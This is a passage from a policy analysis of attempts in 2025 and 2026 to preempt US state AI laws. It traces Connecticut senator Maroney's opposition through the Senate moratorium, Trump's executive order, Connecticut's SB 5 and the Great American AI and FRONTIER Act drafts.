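*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, blamed the failure on poor drafting and on the effort to fit the moratorium into a reconciliation bill. Procedure can't be the whole explanation, because MacDonough approved the provision twice. But the reconciliation rules forced Cruz to tie the moratorium to broadband grants, which gave Republicans from states that wanted the money a new reason to object. The drafting hurt the moratorium more directly, because the phrase about burdens helped break up the deal with Blackburn.

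Her withdrawal was the immediate cause, but many groups had already been pressing Congress to drop the moratorium. Attorneys general from 40 states had written to Congress against the House version. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, led a majority of Republican governors in a similar letter. Parents whose children had died after harm online also appealed to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing a chatbot company that she blamed for her son's suicide. The industry was divided. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, while Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

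The effect of the state lawmakers' letters is harder to trace, but they did reach the Senate. Markey cited the letter from 260 lawmakers, including Maroney, on the day they sent it. When Cantwell and Blackburn held a press conference with two attorneys general on June 18, the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress* listed the 260 lawmakers among the moratorium's opponents. It also listed a group of lawmakers from Connecticut and six other states, probably a reference to the May article that Maroney co-wrote.

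On the Senate floor, Blackburn came close to crediting state legislators. She regretted that she and Cruz had found no compromise to protect "our Governors, our legislators, State legislators, our attorneys general", and members of the US House who had raised concerns. She then argued that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on new technology while the states had acted to protect children and performers. Maroney and his co-authors had argued much the same in May. But she didn't mention either letter, and she had been working on these issues in Congress for years.

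The timing also suggests that the letter did not have a large effect. Hawley had vowed to kill the moratorium in May, before the 260 lawmakers wrote. Blackburn's attachment to the ELVIS Act and her alliance with Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, are enough to explain her position. A Republican senator also probably had more to fear from a Republican governor than from 130 Republican legislators spread across the country.

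The letters most likely helped by showing that opposition to the moratorium was bipartisan. On the floor, Cruz presented the opposition as a left-wing campaign and, as Brown and O'Brien noted, left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed him. Half the signatories of the largest letter were Republicans, which made his account hard to believe.

### Maroney's statement

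Maroney responded the same day in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). He compared state AI rules to a "neighborhood watch for computer programs" and said "our laws prevent AI from treating people unfairly", whether they are applying for work, borrowing money or using public services. He said the ten-year freeze "would have silenced this common-sense protection".

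Connecticut had no such law for private employers or lenders. Its 2023 act dealt only with state agencies, and SB 2 had died in the House, as stated in the press release. The comparison with a neighbourhood watch therefore described the law Maroney wanted, not an existing one that the moratorium would have blocked.

Maroney said Connecticut and other states now had to show "how states can balance innovation with keeping residents truly safe". The moratorium's defeat in the Senate had left them free to try, though Connecticut's regular session for the year was already over.

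## November 2025 to December 2026: new attempts at preemption and Connecticut's law

Republicans in Congress returned to preemption less than five months after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. According to the Center for American Progress, reports emerged on November 17, 2025, that House Republican leaders were considering using the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill, to override state AI laws. President Trump promoted the idea on social media the next day.

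### The defence bill and a second national letter

The Byrd Rule does not apply to the NDAA, so Republicans could have written a plain ban instead of a condition on broadband grants. But they would normally have needed 60 Senate votes, including some from Democrats. The NDAA presumably appealed to them because Congress passes one every year and few senators would want to hold it up over AI.

State lawmakers sent Congress a letter opposing the plan on November 24. ARI, the nonprofit that had promoted the June 2025 letter, published this one too. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports over 290 signatories from 43 states, but its party count of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to 280, the number that also appears in the page's web address. ARI most likely counted the parties when it had 280 signatures, then updated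 the headline and opening as more arrived.

By that count, Republicans made up 37% of the signatories, compared with half in June. Trump's public support for preemption may have deterred some Republicans, though the organisers also had only about a week to collect names.

WSHU's *CT leaders oppose provision to ban state AI regulation* describes the letter, then immediately names Maroney among the lawmakers urging Congress to reject the provision, so he evidently signed it. The signatories warned of a "sweeping pause on policymaking". Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general who also wrote to Congress. The provision did not stay in the defence bill, according to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

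### Trump's executive order

Meanwhile, Trump was preparing to act without Congress. His administration had drafted an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Maroney called the plan "outrageous" in a November 21 statement, *Senator Maroney Opposes Trump’s Draft Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2025), and accused the federal government of "putting the profits of big tech ahead of the people of Connecticut". He also promised to introduce another AI bill in the 2026 session.

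Trump signed the order on December 11. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the broadband money not used to build networks. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the order required the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws and threatened other federal grants.

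The executive order was legally much weaker than the moratorium. A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's law, so a state law stays in force until a court blocks it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote within days that the president has no authority "to ban state AI regulation". The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law already conflicted with a federal statute or the Constitution. The funding threat could work without a court ruling, because legislators have to guess in advance whether federal officials will call their bill onerous.

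The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Interpreted broadly, that exemption covers almost everything Maroney had proposed. But the order was aimed at laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and the administration would decide how to treat a law that fit both descriptions. For example, requiring lenders to explain why their software turned someone down protects consumers but also burdens the companies that sell the software.

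Maroney responded the next day in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Looney & Duff Oppose Trump Executive Order* (2025). He said states had been "the only ones to act" against the harms of social media because of gridlock in Washington, and that the order would stop them from doing the same for AI. Both claims are slightly overstated, since Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that spring and the order could not by itself stop a state from legislating. Duff was more exact in the same release, saying, "Executive orders are not law".

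Maroney then made a new argument, that regulation helps AI to spread because the technology will not reach its full potential "until the majority of people feel safe in using it". In the May 2025 article, he and his co-authors had mostly argued that regulation was worth its cost, which they called modest. If the new argument is right, supporters of preemption are wrong about innovation as well as safety.

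He offered no evidence for this, and it is not obviously true, since people often adopt technologies they distrust. The argument also supports regulating AI without showing that states should do it. A strong federal law might reassure people just as well, and perhaps better, because they would not have to know which state's rules applied. To justify state laws, Maroney still needed his older argument that Congress would not act.

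### SB 5

The bill Maroney promised became SB 5, "An Act Concerning Online Safety". The Connecticut Senate passed it 32 to 4, the same margin as SB 2 the year before. The state House, which had never voted on SB 2, passed SB 5 131 to 17 on May 1, 2026, and Governor Lamont signed it.

Chatbots are the bill's most prominent subject. According to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Duff, Delany Statement on House Passing AI Bill* (2026), companies that operate them must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or signs of self-harm, and must have a protocol for responding with suitable resources. The bill also contains protections on disclosure and discrimination in employment.

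Much of the rest of SB 5 promotes AI. It sets up a regulatory sandbox, offers training to small businesses and nonprofits, and enlists state agencies to connect residents to the online AI academy that the legislature funded in 2025. Maroney said the House had sent a message that "you can both protect residents and promote innovation".

The 2024 version of SB 2 put duties on everyone who built or used software for consequential decisions, including those about housing and hiring. SB 5 targets particular harms. It probably helps job applicants more than rejected tenants, whom SB 2 was also meant to protect. SB 5 also addresses chatbots that talk to suicidal teenagers, which SB 2 was not designed to do because those chatbots aren't deciding who gets a job or a loan.

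Lamont had threatened to veto SB 2 in both years, and he was probably won over more by changes to the bill than by any change in his views. The sandbox had been part of his own rival bill in 2025. He had also said he wanted rules to protect children, though he wanted Washington to write them. In 2024 he had asked for states to act "as a collective", and by 2026 they were beginning to do so on chatbots. ABC News found that a growing number of states, led by both parties, were restricting how chatbots deal with people, especially children.

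According to the same report, after governors vetoed or derailed broad bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, lawmakers in other states returned with narrower ones. Maroney's move from SB 2 to SB 5 was therefore fairly typical. The executive order does not seem to have discouraged legislators much. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that they had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors.

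The first parts of SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026. Lockhart (2026), in *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1*, describes new Connecticut laws starting that day, with provisions on facial recognition, AI training for workers and minors' use of social media.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium in the House, made the next attempt with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, 2026, they published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (GAAIA). According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would for three years preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

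This preemption was seven years shorter than the moratorium and covered far fewer laws. The moratorium would have blocked most rules on how people use AI, while GAAIA dealt only with what a developer does before releasing a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that GAAIA would not preempt laws on use or deployment, laws of general applicability, or common law remedies such as negligence suits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that state laws on companion and commercial chatbots would not be affected.

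Most of SB 5 would therefore probably have survived, but the 2024 version of SB 2 would have fared worse. A property company that screened tenants with AI would still have had to assess the system and notify applicants, because those duties concern the use of AI. But the software's maker could have argued that a duty to prevent discrimination while building its model regulated development, and so was void.

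Unlike the moratorium, GAAIA also included federal rules. Developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, would have to publish reports on them and notify a federal centre of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and hire a federally licensed auditor. State attorneys general could seek injunctions against developers that broke the reporting rules.

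The sponsors relied partly on the patchwork argument. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Obernolte and Trahan added a fairness argument, writing that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". That supports a federal minimum but does not explain why a state should be unable to go further. Brad Carson of ARI objected to that limit, saying the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling".

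### The letter of June 2026

A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress on June 16 to oppose GAAIA's preemption. State Sen. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the letter with Ohio Republican Louis Blessing. Moore's office counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the signers. The Republican share was back to almost half, six months after Trump's order.

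Maroney is among the signatories listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Two Republican state senators from Connecticut, Stephen Harding and Paul Cicarella, also signed. Cicarella had come to support SB 2 after Maroney scaled it back. Another signatory was Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, whose conversations with Maroney had led to the multistate working group.

The signatories complained that GAAIA would override state laws on model development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". They were wrong about catastrophic risks, for which the draft contained a federal framework borrowed largely from laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois. They had a good case on other subjects. The federal duties applied only to frontier developers, but the preemption covered the development of any AI model. For example, California's AB 2013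 makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office confirmed, in a document released with the draft, that GAAIA would preempt that law. The closest federal substitute was a pilot programme to design a template for documenting models and data.

The legislators also predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize" the provision in court against laws that Congress had meant to spare. The line between development and use invites such lawsuits because one law can involve both. If a state lets employers buy only hiring software that its maker has tested for bias, the state is regulating a purchase, but the testing happens before release.

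The proposal Maroney opposed was much milder than the one he had fought in 2025 and would have left most of his new law in force. The signatories said they stood "ready to collaborate on thoughtful national policy", so they were not against every federal law. But they did not say in the letter what kind of preemption, if any, they would accept in exchange for a federal law.

### From GAAIA to the FRONTIER Act

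GAAIA remained a draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI had opposed it within hours, as DLA Piper noted, and members of both parties criticised it. On July 23 its six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a smaller bill based on GAAIA's rules for frontier models.

*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the new bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". The bill would regulate transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier models, outside audits, and incident reports, and states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in those areas. It expressly preserves laws protecting minors, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and generally applicable laws. California's training-data law would probably survive this version, and SB 5's chatbot and employment rules look safe.

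These changes met much of the June letter's complaint, but the letter did not necessarily cause them. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both versions, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" but did not mention state legislators. The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

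### The position in December 2026

The federal government has gone to court over at least one state AI law since Trump signed the order. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's AI Act, the 2024 law modelled on Maroney's bill. ABC News had written in June that the White House had given no indication of challenging a state's AI law in court or withholding money. By then Colorado had already rewritten its law during the litigation, and perhaps in response to it, so that report either missed the department's action or did not count it as enforcement of the order.

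No court ruled on the Colorado suits before Governor Polis signed the replacement law on May 14. The new law relies on notices, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". It thus resembles SB 2 as it stood in May 2025, after Maroney cut the bill down to its disclosure duties. The lawsuits may have sped up the replacement, but Polis had doubted the original law for years.

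In August the Justice Department also backed xAI in a suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view in someone else's case. The filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's promise to leave consumer and child protection alone. It also makes Maroney's June 2025 warning about deepfake pornography look more credible than it did at the time, though the threat came from a lawsuit rather than the moratorium.

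On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the law named in the proposal.

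After the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. According to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), Senate Democrats are debating how to set rules for AI quickly. Another broad moratorium without federal standards now has little chance of passing, but preemption as part of a law that sets such standards is still quite possible. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections could produce a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

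Trahan has already moved towards the states' position with a new summary of the FRONTIER Act, published on November 19, that calls for "floor preemption". Under this approach, the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This would answer Carson's objection to a federal ceiling, but developers would face stricter rules in some states than in others, which Obernolte has been trying to prevent since the moratorium. Their bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so the two will have to settle the wording before they can reintroduce it.
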